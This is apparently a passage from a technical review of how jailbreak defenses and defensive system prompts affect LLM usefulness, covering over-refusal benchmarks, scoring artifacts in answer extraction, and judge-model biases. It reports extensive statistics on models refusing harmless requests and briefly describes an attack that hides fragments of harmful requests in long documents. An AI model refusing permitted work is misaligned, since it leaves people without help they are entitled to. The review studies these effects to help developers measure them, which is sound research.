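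*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) relied almost entirely on language models to build its test set. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, wrote up to 2,000 harmful requests in each of ten categories, then rewrote each as five requests that sound risky but aren't. A request for ways to kill a person might become one about making a realistic prop knife for a play. Three other models voted on whether each rewritten request was safe, and the researchers kept about 80,000 that a majority judged safe. They estimate that if one in ten rewritten requests was harmful before the vote, about 1.8 percent of those accepted are harmful.

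OR-Bench introduced a large new collection of test requests because XSTest seemed to have become too easy. Llama 3 (70B) answered nearly all of XSTest's safe questions properly, but it refused 37.7 percent of the requests in OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,000. Both results are for the model without any defense, on requests that are supposed to be harmless.

The hard subset exaggerates how often models refuse harmless requests, though, because the researchers built it from requests that at least three leading models had refused. Cui and colleagues say the full collection is a better guide to normal use. Claude 2.1 refused 73 percent of the full collection and 99.8 percent of the hard subset. A set like this can also hide how much a defense increases refusals. Claude 3 Opus already refused 91 percent of the hard subset, so no defensive prompt could have raised its rate by more than 9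 points.

Defensive text had large effects on models with more room to get worse. Cui and colleagues used a system prompt to tell four models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate then rose by about 55 percentage points on harmless requests but only about 35 points on harmful ones. Mistral Large's rose by about 10 points on harmless requests and 20 points on harmful ones. In a separate test of several jailbreak defenses on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 (70B), in-context examples of refusals caused the most refusals of both harmless and harmful requests.

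| | XSTest | PHTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive-looking requests | 250 | 3,260 | about 80,000, with a hard subset of about 1,000 |
| Who wrote them | Researchers | A search program aimed at three open models | A model that rewrote harmful requests |
| Who judged them harmless | Researchers | Researchers | Three models, by majority vote |
| Separate label for debatable requests | No | Yes | No |
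| Harmful requests for comparison | 200 | None | 600 |

Labeling debatable requests separately can reverse a conclusion. On XSTest, Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet refused about as often as Claude 2.1, which suggested that the newer models were no better. On PHTest, the newer models did better, especially on requests where a refusal is plainly wrong. An and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 refused 70 percent of the harmless prompts, while Haiku refused 44 percent and Sonnet 34 percent. On the controversial prompts, the rate fell less, from 87 percent for Claude 2.1 to 69 percent for Haiku and 62 percent for Sonnet.

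### Refusals on ordinary tasks

USEBench also scored the two kinds of request differently, using accuracy for one and refusals for the other. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) counted refusals on both. They tested diffusion language models, which start from a row of blanks and fill them in over many rounds instead of writing from left to right. They mainly studied their own jailbreak detector and included the self-reminder for comparison.

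The test used 180 requests from each of four sets. Three sets contain ordinary questions: ARC-Challenge (school science), MATH-500 (mathematics) and MBPP (short Python programs). The requests from the fourth, XSTest, are harmless but look dangerous. A classifier called WildGuard labeled which replies were refusals, and the table shows the percentage refused.

| | ARC-Challenge | MATH-500 | MBPP | XSTest |
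|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B, no defense | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 12.22 |
| LLaDA-8B, self-reminder | 0.00 | 2.78 | 0.00 | 20.56 |
| LLaDA-1.5, no defense | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |
| LLaDA-1.5, self-reminder | 0.00 | 1.67 | 0.00 | 20.56 |
| Dream-7B, no defense | 1.11 | 2.22 | 0.00 | 28.33 |
| Dream-7B, self-reminder | 0.56 | 6.67 | 0.63 | 27.49 |

On LLaDA-8B, the self-reminder raised the average refusal rate on ordinary tasks to 0.93 percent and the refusal rate on XSTest by 8.34 percentage points. Hazimeh and colleagues rightly conclude that a low rate on standard tasks doesn't guarantee a low rate on XSTest. The refusal rate on math was higher than the average, with five of 180 problems refused.

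Dream-7B is an exception to this pattern. The self-reminder barely changed its XSTest refusal rate but tripled its refusals in mathematics, from 4 problems to 12. RPO, another defense that appends a machine-generated string, raised Dream-7B's refusal rate on the Python tasks from zero to 11.70 percent and doubled its XSTest rate to 57.97 percent. A tester who ran only sensitive-looking requests would have missed the added refusals in mathematics and Python. The study didn't measure whether the answers to the ordinary tasks were still correct.

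*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports very different figures for the same models. LLaDA with the self-reminder refused 84.6 percent of XSTest, four times the rate that Hazimeh and colleagues found, and still solved 80.4 percent of the GSM8K word problems. The two teams may have used different wording, questions, generation settings or definitions of a refusal. Until someone explains the difference, neither refusal rate is a reliable estimate of the self-reminder's effect on LLaDA. Both teams did find that the model can handle ordinary problems while refusing far more questions that merely sound dangerous.

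### Why the two kinds react differently

A simple model accounts for most of these results. Suppose the language model gives each request a score s for how dangerous it looks, and refuses when s is above a threshold t. A defensive prompt lowers t. An algebra problem scores so far below t that the language model still answers it. A question about killing a Python process scores just below t, so even a small drop in t can turn an answer into a refusal.

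An and colleagues found evidence that sensitive-looking requests are near the refusal threshold. They ranked XSTest's safe and harmful questions by how likely Llama 2 was to begin its reply with a refusal. A randomly chosen harmful question ranked above a randomly chosen safe one about 79 percent of the time. That is well above chance, but the two groups still overlap a good deal. A prompt that lowers the threshold enough to make the model refuse the harmful requests in the overlap will make it refuse harmless ones too.

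*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for system prompts. Response bias is a model's general readiness to refuse, and discriminability is its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. In the simple model, a system prompt mostly moves t and does less to separate the scores.

One exception comes from tests on fairly recent models. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that break a harmful request into fragments and hide them in a long document. As a defense, they tried a system prompt that tells the model to consider whether the combined information could do harm. They then gave the models 100 harmless but sensitive queries at three context lengths. The first two columns show the percentage of attacks that failed to get fully harmful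 help.

| | Attacks stopped, no prompt | Attacks stopped, with prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, with prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 78 | 99 | 2.3 | 13.3 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 68 | 97 | 4.7 | 11.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 76 | 3.3 | 1.7 |

GPT-5.2 and GPT-oss-20b behave as the threshold model predicts. GPT-4.1 had by far the largest gain in safety, yet it refused slightly fewer harmless queries, which a lower threshold can't produce. The prompt may have led GPT-4.1 to combine the fragments and detect a danger it had been missing, which would raise the scores of harmful requests without changing those of harmless ones. Perhaps a defense interferes less with harmless tasks when it supplies a consideration the model lacked than when it repeats one the model already applies.

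Fu and colleagues counted only full refusals, so their rates would be higher under the rule in USEBench. They didn't test the prompt on ordinary tasks, so their results don't show whether it also affected accuracy.

The threshold model covers only refusals, so it can't explain why goal prioritization made Qwen2-7B much worse at mathematics but no more likely to refuse harmless requests in the benchmark by Zhang, Chen and colleagues.

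### Tests on newer models

GPT-5.2 is the newest model in these comparisons, and OpenAI has since replaced it. Work on later models is more informative about system prompts than about how much jailbreak defenses interfere with harmless tasks.

*RefusalBench* (2026) sent 141 prompts about biological research to 19 models in May 2026, five times each, with the same short, neutral system prompt. It also separately tested four framings of the system prompt. Across these framings, refusal rates varied by at most 6.7 percentage points for Anthropic's models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other models in that test. Some of the prompts could serve harmful research, so not every refusal was false, and none of the framings was a jailbreak defense. But the result makes it unlikely that newer models in general have stopped being sensitive to a few added words.

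*Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, uses FORTRESS, a test that pairs each of 500 adversarial prompts with a harmless twin on the same subject. The developer automatically adds a system message, which raised the safety score from 58.4 to 67.0. With the message, the model scored 96.4 for helpfulness on the harmless twins. Measuring how much the message reduces helpfulness requires comparing that score with the model's score on the twins without the message.

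*Between a Rock and a Hard Place* (2025) describes FalseReject, a newer collection of sensitive-looking requests with 16,000 queries in 44 categories and a part labeled by hand. It is also offered as training data, so a model may score well only because its developer trained it on FalseReject. *EVOREFUSE* presents a method that keeps altering harmless instructions until models refuse them. Such prompts are useful for finding weaknesses, but they were selected because a model had failed on them, a drawback they share with PHTest and the hard part of OR-Bench.

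### Assembling a test set

A developer who wants to know what a defensive prompt costs can build a suitable test set in a few days.

1. Take ordinary requests from the service's own logs, or from public tasks that resemble them. Include some that call for long answers, where guarded wording can show up.
2. Take sensitive-looking requests from more than one source. XSTest allows comparison with older results. The harmless part of PHTest or a random sample of the full OR-Bench adds harder requests. Then write some for the service's own field, because a pharmacy's assistant will get questions about overdoses that no general collection covers well.
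3. Have two people label every sensitive-looking request as harmless, controversial or harmful before they see any model's reply. Keep the controversial ones as a separate group.
4. Don't pick requests because the model under test refuses them. Run the undefended model first, and if it already refuses most of a group, find an easier group, since a defense can't add many refusals there.
5. Include harmful counterparts, such as the 200 in XSTest, and score them separately. A refusal is the right answer to these, and counting it as false would inflate the cost.
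6. Run every request with and without the defense, using the same model version and settings, and put the defensive text exactly where it will go in the finished product. Read a sample of the refusals to make sure that the model is refusing the user's request and not the defense's own example.
7. Report ordinary, harmless sensitive-looking and controversial requests on separate lines. Give each line its score before and after, with full and partial refusals in different columns.

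Merging the lines into one number, as Mai and colleagues do with an index that also includes attack success, can hide the difference between the two groups of users. With the self-reminder on Llama 3, accuracy falls by 2 points and refusals rise by 57 points, so the plain average of about 30 points describes neither group.

The effect on users also depends on how often they make sensitive-looking requests. Cui and colleagues note that random samples of natural prompts contain very few that models wrongly refuse, so researchers had to build special collections. If one request in a hundred looks dangerous, a 57-point increase in refusals of those requests raises the overall refusal rate by about half a point. On a service for emergency nurses, where the share might be one in three, the same increase raises it by 19 points.

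## Scoring benchmark answers: wrong, refused or unreadable

Ordinary test questions usually come with an answer key, and a program marks the model's answers. It searches the text for something in the expected form, such as a letter after "the answer is", and compares it with the key. A model can therefore lose a point by refusing to answer, answering in a form the program can't read, or getting the answer wrong, and the accuracy score doesn't distinguish between these.

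This is a bigger problem for defensive prompts than for most other changes to a model's input, because a defensive prompt tells the model how to respond. If the prompt makes the model add a safety check or a warning, the score can drop sharply even though the model is as good at arithmetic as before.

### Three shares in one score

We can write accuracy as a product:

accuracy = a × r × c

Here a is the share of questions that the model attempts, r is the share of those attempts that the program can read, and c is the share of readable answers that are correct. These are invented figures for a test of 1,000 math problems:

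| | Attempted (a) | Readable (r) | Correct (c) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| With defense | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.09 |

Without the defense, the model attempts 980 problems, the program can read about 970 of the answers, and about 805 match the key. With the defense, the model attempts 970 problems, but the program can read only about 116 of the answers, and 93 match. Accuracy falls by 71 points, mostly because the program can't read the answers, which the accuracy figure alone doesn't show. Among the answers it can read, the share that are correct falls only from 83 to 80 percent. If the program could read 99 percent of the defended answers too, accuracy would be 0.97 × 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.77, a loss of about 4 points.

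Because the shares multiply, their logarithms add up, which lets us divide the loss between them:

ln(0.093/0.805) = ln(0.97/0.98) + ln(0.12/0.99) + ln(0.80/0.83)

−2.16 = −0.01 − 2.11 − 0.04

Unreadable answers account for about 98 percent of the loss. The 0.77 is right only if these answers are correct as often as the others. They may be correct less often, since a model that fails to follow the required format may also make more mistakes on the problem. A person would have to read a sample of them to find out.

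Few papers on defenses publish these shares. *SecurityLingua* (Li, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) at least reports a refusal rate beside each accuracy score for GPT-4, and its figures show that leaving refused questions out of the score can make a loss look like a gain. It tests several defenses, including a perplexity filter, which blocks prompts whose wording looks improbable. With the filter, GPT-4's accuracy on ARC, a set of school science questions, rose from 94.0 to 96.1 percent, while 5.7 percent of the questions were refused. A system that refuses 5.7 percent of the questions can answer at most 94.3 percent correctly, so the accuracy figure must leave out the refused questions. Counting them as failures lowers accuracy to 90.6 percent, 3.4 points below the score without the filter. On the GSM8K word problems, the filter refused 18.6 percent, and the same correction turns a rise from 50.5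 to 51.9 percent into a fall to about 42.

### What happens to an unreadable answer

Benchmarks differ in what they do when the program finds no answer. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of the MMLU exam, with over 12,000 questions and usually ten options instead of four. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-Pro*, describe a program that first searches for "answer is" followed by a letter, then for "Answer:" followed by a letter. If both searches fail, it picks one of the options at random. An unreadable answer therefore earns about a tenth of a point on average, and the formula becomes

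accuracy = a·r·c + (1 − a·r)·g

where g is the chance of guessing correctly. It is slightly above 0.10, because 17 percent of the questions have fewer than ten options. A model that refused every question would score about 0.1, and so would a model that answered every question in a form the program couldn't read. On GSM8K the answer is a number, so a random guess would almost never help, and the same two models would score about zero.

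The guess may not be truly random. *ABCD* (2026), a study of bias in multiple-choice tests, quotes the search pattern behind this last step, which matches the last standalone capital letter from A to J. The word "I" fits that pattern, so if a reply ended with "I can't help with that", the program would record option I. Questions with eight options or fewer have no option I, so refusals could score slightly below chance on them.

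Unreadable answers are common even without a defense. In *MEENA (PersianMMMU)* (2025), a benchmark of Persian exam questions, search patterns found no choice in about half of the replies, and the researchers had a language model read those replies instead. *Right Answer, Wrong Score* (2025) compares search patterns, the probabilities that a model assigns to each option, a trained answer extractor and human readers, and finds that these methods can give the same model different scores. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) finds that the scores of models that reason before answering are highly sensitive to the extraction method. A defense that changes how a model lays out its answer can therefore change the model's score under one method but not another.

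### Eleven defenses on three models

The most alarming published losses come from *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, the July 2026 benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. They tested eleven defenses, only some of which are prompts. For refusals they used six small open models, and for accuracy they used three of the six. These are the GSM8K results:

| Defense | What it does | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2-7B |
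|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Perplexity filter | Blocks improbable wording | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| LlamaGuard | A second model inspects the answer | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Self-Exam | The model inspects its own answer | 0.81 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| ICD | Shows a refused example | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Self-reminder | Asks for responsible answers | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| SmoothLLM | Answers several altered copies of the request | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.72 |
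| Retokenization | Splits the words into different tokens | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Self-Paraphrase | Rewords the request first | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Self-Defend | Checks the request before answering | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Intention analysis | Identifies the request's intention first | 0.62 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Goal prioritization | Ranks safety above helpfulness | 0.08 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

No defense improved a score, and most of the large losses depended heavily on the model. Mistral kept most of its score with goal prioritization but lost 54 points with intention analysis. Llama lost only 19 points with intention analysis. No model lost as much as two points with ICD.

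Zhang and colleagues also used IFEval and three subjects from MMLU-Pro. IFEval has about 500 prompts with instructions that a program can check. The MMLU-Pro samples had 900 questions on health and about 1,300 each on law and math. Each cell below gives the scores for Llama, Mistral and Qwen2 in that order.

| | IFEval | Health | Law | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 0.75 / 0.51 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.42 / 0.49 | 0.31 / 0.24 / 0.31 | 0.48 / 0.26 / 0.56 |
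| ICD | 0.74 / 0.53 / 0.56 | 0.36 / 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.31 / 0.23 / 0.28 | 0.46 / 0.25 / 0.55 |
| Self-reminder | 0.76 / 0.51 / 0.56 | 0.15 / 0.37 / 0.48 | 0.09 / 0.21 / 0.32 | 0.21 / 0.19 / 0.34 |
| Intention analysis | 0.43 / 0.34 / 0.31 | 0.18 / 0.24 / 0.10 | 0.20 / 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.11 / 0.11 / 0.09 |
| Goal prioritization | 0.48 / 0.37 / 0.45 | 0.07 / 0.16 / 0.07 | 0.09 / 0.14 / 0.09 | 0.11 / 0.13 / 0.11 |
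| LlamaGuard | 0.74 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.15 / 0.14 / 0.15 | 0.09 / 0.09 / 0.10 | 0.48 / 0.26 / 0.56 |

ICD appears to do almost no harm to GSM8K scores, but it lowered Llama's health score by 17 points. Most of its other effects are too small to mean much. When Wang and colleagues tried 24 ordinary prompt styles on MMLU-Pro, scores moved by about 2 percent, so any added text might have caused changes that small.

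The refusal tests used everyday requests from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations, and safe but sensitive-looking questions from XSTest. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into full answers, full refusals and partial refusals, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand. With the self-reminder, full refusals of everyday requests rose by at most 1.2 percentage points on any model tested. With goal prioritization, they stayed at or below 3.2 percent on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2. But goal prioritization raised full refusals of the XSTest questions on some models, from 6.8 to 20.9 percent on DeepSeek and from 0.8 to 16.4 percent on Phi. Intention analysis raised refusals of everyday requests too, for example from 1.6 to 14.2 percent on DeepSeek.

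These rates are less precise than they look. They move in steps of about 0.4 points, which suggests they are based on roughly 250 everyday requests rather than the 1,000 the paper describes. Qwen2's fall from 1.6 to 1.2 percent with goal prioritization would then be a single request. The partial refusal rates are even harder to interpret. With retokenization, Phi has 40.2 percent full refusals and 70.9 percent partial ones, which add up to more than 100, so the partial figure must include the full refusals. But Mistral with Self-Defend has 67.7 percent full refusals and only 0.8 percent partial ones, so the partial figure can't include the full refusals in that case.

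A developer who chooses a defense by accuracy alone may also pick one that refuses many harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues recommend simple filters such as the perplexity filter for general-purpose assistants, partly because it leaves accuracy almost unchanged. But in their tests, it caused full refusals of 43 to 45 percent of everyday requests on all six models. The filter evidently blocks many ordinary questions but lets the math problems through.

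Goal prioritization also made the two models whose math scores collapsed, Llama and Qwen2, less likely to refuse harmful questions. Zhang and colleagues measured the share of XSTest's harmful questions that each model failed to refuse. The defense raised this share from 7.5 to 25.6 percent on Llama and from 15.0 to 18.6 percent on Qwen2. On Mistral, which lost little on GSM8K, it lowered the share from 28.0 to 10.6 percent. These questions are asked directly, without a jailbreak, and a muddled reply that gives no real help may count as a failure to refuse. Still, the results give a developer no reason to accept a large loss on Llama or Qwen2 in return for safety.

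### Lost ability or lost answers?

With goal prioritization, Llama and Qwen2 score like models that gave no answer the scoring program could read. Their scores on all three MMLU-Pro subjects are between 0.07 and 0.11, close to what random guessing would earn. On GSM8K, where guessing doesn't help, they are 0.08 and 0.02. But a model that had lost all its ability would score the same, so the scores alone aren't enough to tell which happened.

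LlamaGuard inspects only the finished answer and doesn't change the question or the model's reasoning, so it can't make Llama worse at law. Yet Llama's law score fell from 0.31 to 0.09 with LlamaGuard, presumably because the filter withheld most of the answers. Llama's law score was nearly the same with the self-reminder and with goal prioritization, 0.09 after rounding. With LlamaGuard, the other two models also scored 0.09 and 0.10 in law, while all three math scores barely changed. This law test therefore probably gives a score of about 0.09 when there are no usable answers, regardless of how good the model is at law.

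The low refusal rates make it less likely that the models were declining the exam questions. If Qwen2 rarely refused everyday requests with goal prioritization, it probably didn't refuse 98 percent of grade-school word problems. Its everyday answers were also nearly normal in length, averaging 346 tokens compared with 355. The most likely explanation is that the program couldn't read the answers, especially since goal prioritization calls for a two-part reply that starts with a safety check. But this evidence is indirect, and refusal rates on everyday requests may not match those on math problems. The perplexity filter refused many everyday requests but hardly any math problems, and the opposite could also happen.

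Mistral's results suggest the same thing. With goal prioritization, its GSM8K score fell only from 0.55 to 0.48, but its health score fell from 0.42 to 0.16. It seems unlikely that a prompt would erase most of a model's medical knowledge and leave its arithmetic largely intact. A more plausible explanation is that the scoring program could find a number in Mistral's replies but not a letter after "answer is".

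On GSM8K, goal prioritization lowers Llama's score to 10 percent of its original value and Qwen2's to about 2.5 percent. If both models still attempted and solved as many problems as before, the program must have failed to read at least 90 percent of Llama's answers and 97 percent of Qwen2's. That many failures are plausible when every reply follows the same unexpected layout.

The same reasoning is weaker for the self-reminder on Llama. About 40 percent of the answers would have to be unreadable to explain the score of 0.48, but the reminder doesn't ask for any particular answer format. Llama's IFEval score rose from 0.75 to 0.76, so it still followed explicit instructions well. Perhaps the reminder made it answer some problems without working through them. Wang and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning improved GPT-4o's MMLU-Pro score by 19 percent, so a prompt that suppressed it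 would make more answers wrong.

Other collapses in the table probably have other causes. Mistral scored 0.01 on GSM8K with Self-Defend, but refusals may explain much of that loss, since it also refused 67.7 percent of everyday requests. Self-Paraphrase can change a number or drop a condition when it rewords a problem, so the model may solve the reworded problem correctly and still be marked wrong.

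The results for intention analysis are harder to explain. It lowered Mistral's GSM8K score from 55 to 1 percent, while Li and colleagues found that the same defense raised GPT-4's from 50.5 to 54.2 percent with no refusals. GPT-4 may handle a two-step prompt better. But the two tests must have differed, because GPT-4 without a defense scored 30 points below the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B in the other study. Different instructions or a different scoring program could explain that gap, and either could also change the measured effect of the defense.

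Zhang and colleagues didn't measure format failure, so it is an inference from the pattern of scores. They attribute such losses to "stronger internal scrutiny" interfering with normal capability. They don't state how their program extracted answers from GSM8K or MMLU-Pro, or whether they used the random guess that MMLU-Pro's creators describe. Their appendix has token counts and examples of refusals but no graded math answers. In one part of it they say they release their code and evaluation logs, but in another they promise the code and data "on acceptance". With the logs, anyone could test the inference by counting the GSM8K replies that contain the right number but received no credit.

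### A study that found almost no loss

Two months earlier, in May 2026, Xu and colleagues reached a very different result with Security Cube, their framework for testing attacks and defenses. They applied five defenses to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the model on logic, arithmetic, probability, calculus, graduate-level mathematics and questions about the NFL, the American football league. The self-reminder caused "little to no accuracy drop", as did LlamaGuard and a filter that reads the model's internal activity. The main losses came from Aligner, which rewrites finished answers and can spoil correct ones.

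The reminder did affect the model. Xu and colleagues tested it against 13 kinds of attack on the same Llama model, and it stopped at least 62 percent of the attacks of each kind that would otherwise have succeeded. They explain the result on ordinary tasks by saying that a system prompt does no harm when the question is benign, which mostly restates the finding. They show the changes in a bar chart without giving figures in the text, so a small loss is hard to distinguish from none.

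| | Xu and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B |
| Tasks | Logic, four kinds of mathematics, NFL questions | Word problems, checkable instructions, exam questions in health, law and math |
| Number of questions | Not stated | About 500 to 1,300 per test |
| Temperature (randomness of the output) | 0.1 | Not stated |
| Place of the reminder | System message | System message |
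| Rule for reading answers | Not stated | Not stated |
| Effect of the self-reminder | Little or none | GSM8K from 0.81 to 0.48, IFEval from 0.75 to 0.76 |

The choice of tasks is enough to explain why the two studies got different results for LlamaGuard. Zhang and colleagues found its large losses in law and health, which Xu and colleagues didn't test, and both teams found almost no loss in mathematics. But the choice of tasks can't explain why they disagree about the self-reminder, because Zhang and colleagues found a 33-point loss on simple word problems while Xu and colleagues found almost none in arithmetic.

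Mai and colleagues found that Llama 3's accuracy on MMLU questions fell by only two points with the reminder, which supports the smaller estimate. Llama 3.1 may react differently, but the two models are closely related and the same size, so a 30-point difference in lost ability would be surprising. The wording of the reminder or the way the program read the answers seems a more likely cause. Running both models with the same reminder, questions and marking program would show which it is. Until then, neither study gives a dependable estimate of the self-reminder's effect on Llama models' mathematics.

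### When an unreadable answer is a real failure

Mai and colleagues deliberately marked answers outside the required format as wrong, whereas we have so far treated unreadable answers as a flaw in the measurement. Their reason is that a reply that ignores the user's instructions may be useless in an automated process. For example, if a company's software copies the model's choice into a database, it can't use a correct answer that it can't find.

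This rule strongly affects their results. Without any defense, Mistral-7B v0.2 scored 0.18, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing among the four options. After retraining with SafeUnlearn, a defense meant to make a model forget harmful knowledge, it scored 0.50. Mai and colleagues read the replies and found that the model had become better at answering in the required format, not more intelligent. Llama 2's score of 0.03 with ICD is also too far below chance for wrong choices alone to explain.

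Mai and colleagues are right that a strict score measures something real, but it applies only to software that reads answers the way the benchmark does. For a company whose software depended on that exact format, Mistral v0.2 would have failed on more than four questions in five, and SafeUnlearn would have been a great improvement. A person using a chat assistant can find the answer wherever it appears, and another company's program may accept more or fewer formats.

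The cause also determines what a developer can do about the loss. If the defense makes the model put a safety check before its answer, a few lines of code may be enough to remove it, but no change to the marking program will help if the defense makes the model reason badly. A developer who sees only the strict score could reject a defense that needs just a small repair, while one who sees only the tolerant score could install a defense that breaks their software.

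### A scoring procedure

IFEval already allows for this distinction. It has a strict score and a loose one that forgives small differences in form. Zhang and colleagues describe both but print only one IFEval figure for each defense and model. Developers can score any test with an answer key both ways, with little extra work:

1. Save every raw reply from the runs with and without the defense. Record whether the model stopped by itself or reached the length limit, because a long safety check can use up the space for the answer.
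2. Mark the replies with the strict program that the finished product will use, and sort them into refused, unreadable, wrong and correct. Turn off any random guessing. Calculate a, r and c for each run, and keep refused questions in the total when calculating accuracy.
3. Read about 50 unreadable replies and 50 replies marked wrong from each run. Look for correct answers that the program missed, and for numbers or letters that it took from the wrong place, such as the safety check. Read some replies marked correct too, since the program can also give credit by accident.
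4. Mark all the replies again with a more tolerant program, and use the same one for both runs. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) describes one that tries a series of search patterns and then has GPT-4o-mini extract the chosen letter, with the model's reading taking precedence. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2025) uses a language model only when the patterns fail, which is cheaper but keeps any mistakes that the patterns make.
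5. Check that the extracting model doesn't answer the questions itself. Allow it to report that a reply contains no answer, then give it some refusals and some replies with the final answer deleted. If it still returns correct answers, its scores will be too high.
6. Publish the strict score, the tolerant score and the three shares for both runs.

In the invented example, suppose the tolerant program can read every attempt from the undefended model and 98 percent of those from the defended one. Of the attempts it can read, 83 percent are correct for the undefended model and 79 percent for the defended one. The undefended model then scores 0.98 × 1.00 × 0.83 = 0.81, and the defended model scores 0.97 × 0.98 × 0.79 = 0.75. The defense lowers the score by 6 points for people who read the answers themselves, but by 71 points for a company that keeps its old program.

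## Judging the quality of open-ended answers

Most requests to an assistant have no single correct answer. Researchers therefore usually have a second language model, called the judge, grade the replies to requests such as those for a wedding speech or advice about a noisy neighbor. A judge can detect losses that accuracy scores and refusal counts miss, such as answers that have become shorter or vaguer. But its grades also depend on length and style, and a defensive prompt can change both.

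The case for using language models as judges rests largely on *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), which compared models' preferences with those of 58 experts and thousands of chatbot users. Strong models agreed with people more than 80 percent of the time, about as often as the experts agreed with each other. However, those people were comparing different chatbots. Agreement could be lower for answers from the same model with and without a defense, because they may differ only in a warning or a missing detail.

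### Ratings and comparisons

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) distinguishes three ways of using a judge. The judge can rate one answer by itself, check an answer against a reference that contains the right information, or choose between two answers. Tests of defenses mostly use the first and third.

With ratings, the utility change is the average rating with the defense minus the average without it. The judge never sees the two answers together, so it may give both an 8 even if one leaves out something useful. With comparisons, the usual result is a win rate against a fixed reference model:

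win rate = (wins + ½ · ties) / number of requests

A weak reference can hide a loss in quality, as may have happened with GPT-4's unchanged win rate in the goal prioritization paper. A very strong reference can hide one too. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the reference on 750 requests. The strongest, OpenAI's o3, beat every other model on about 500 of them. If a defense made one of those losing answers somewhat worse, it would still lose, and the win rate wouldn't change. References of middling strength gave the most reliable rankings. *Language Model Council* (2024) reports that GPT-4-0613 was too weak a reference, which inflated the other models' scores and made the best ones hard to tell apart.

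A test of a defense can compare the defended and undefended models directly, without a third model. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend direct comparison when there are three or fewer systems, or when one of them is a natural baseline, as the undefended model is here. The judge sees both answers to each request, in both orders in case it favors whichever comes first, and a win rate of 50 percent means no overall preference. Suppose that over 200 requests the judge prefers the defended answer 50 times and the undefended one 90 times, with 60 ties. Counting each tie as half a win, the defended model's win rate is (50 + 30) / 200, or 40 percent. The win rate doesn't show how much worse the answers are, so it helps to have the judge separate slight preferences from clear ones.

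*Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) uses a similar design. It runs AlpacaEval with Vicuna-13B's answers as the reference, because Vicuna-13B is one of the models it defends.

### How length and caveats shift the score

A judge's random mistakes mostly cancel out over many requests. Its consistent preferences don't, because a defense tends to push answers in the same direction every time. As a rough model,

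measured change = ΔQ + β · ΔL + γ · ΔC

where ΔQ is the real change in quality, ΔL the change in length and ΔC the change in the number of caveats. β and γ are how much the judge rewards each, beyond any real use to the reader. A preference for length can exaggerate the loss from shorter answers, as may have happened in the goal prioritization paper. If the judge overvalues caveats, a defense that adds them looks better than it is.

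Newer versions of AlpacaEval try to remove the effect of length. Luo and Han (2026), in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, write the length-controlled win rate as

100 · E[σ(Q + 0 + D)]

The function σ turns a number into a probability, Q is the model's quality relative to the reference, and D is the difficulty of the instruction. The zero replaces a term for length, so the result estimates how often the model would win if length had no effect. The formula has no term for caveats. It can also hide a real loss of quality, because the defense may have made an answer worse by cutting useful material. Testers should therefore report the win rate with and without length control, along with the average length of the answers.

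Caveats can make a judge rate an answer higher or lower. A judge told to reward completeness may treat a warning as extra content, while one told to reward directness may treat it as padding. Either may be right, since a warning about mixing bleach and ammonia is useful and a sentence about being a responsible AI isn't. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that automated judges make confident errors, including on pairs of answers designed to mislead them through style, and advises against relying on any of them alone for an important decision.

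Judge models can identify disclaimers more consistently than they can rate general quality. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) used three judge models to look for refusals and disclaimers in translations and summaries. On Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was about 0.98 for refusals and 0.75 to 0.80 for disclaimers. The judges agreed so little about general quality that the researchers dropped that measure. A tester can ask a judge whether each answer contains a disclaimer and report the share that do alongside the quality score.

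### More refusals but higher quality

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, measured both refusals and quality on the same answers. They tested 16 defenses inside an agent, a system in which one model can call tools before a final model answers. One of the final models was Llama-3.1-8B, and the requests were XSTest's 250 safe questions. The judge, GPT-5-mini, counted full and partial refusals together and gave each answer three scores:

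- Relevancy measures how directly the answer addresses the question.
- Response quality covers relevance, clarity, completeness and responsiveness.
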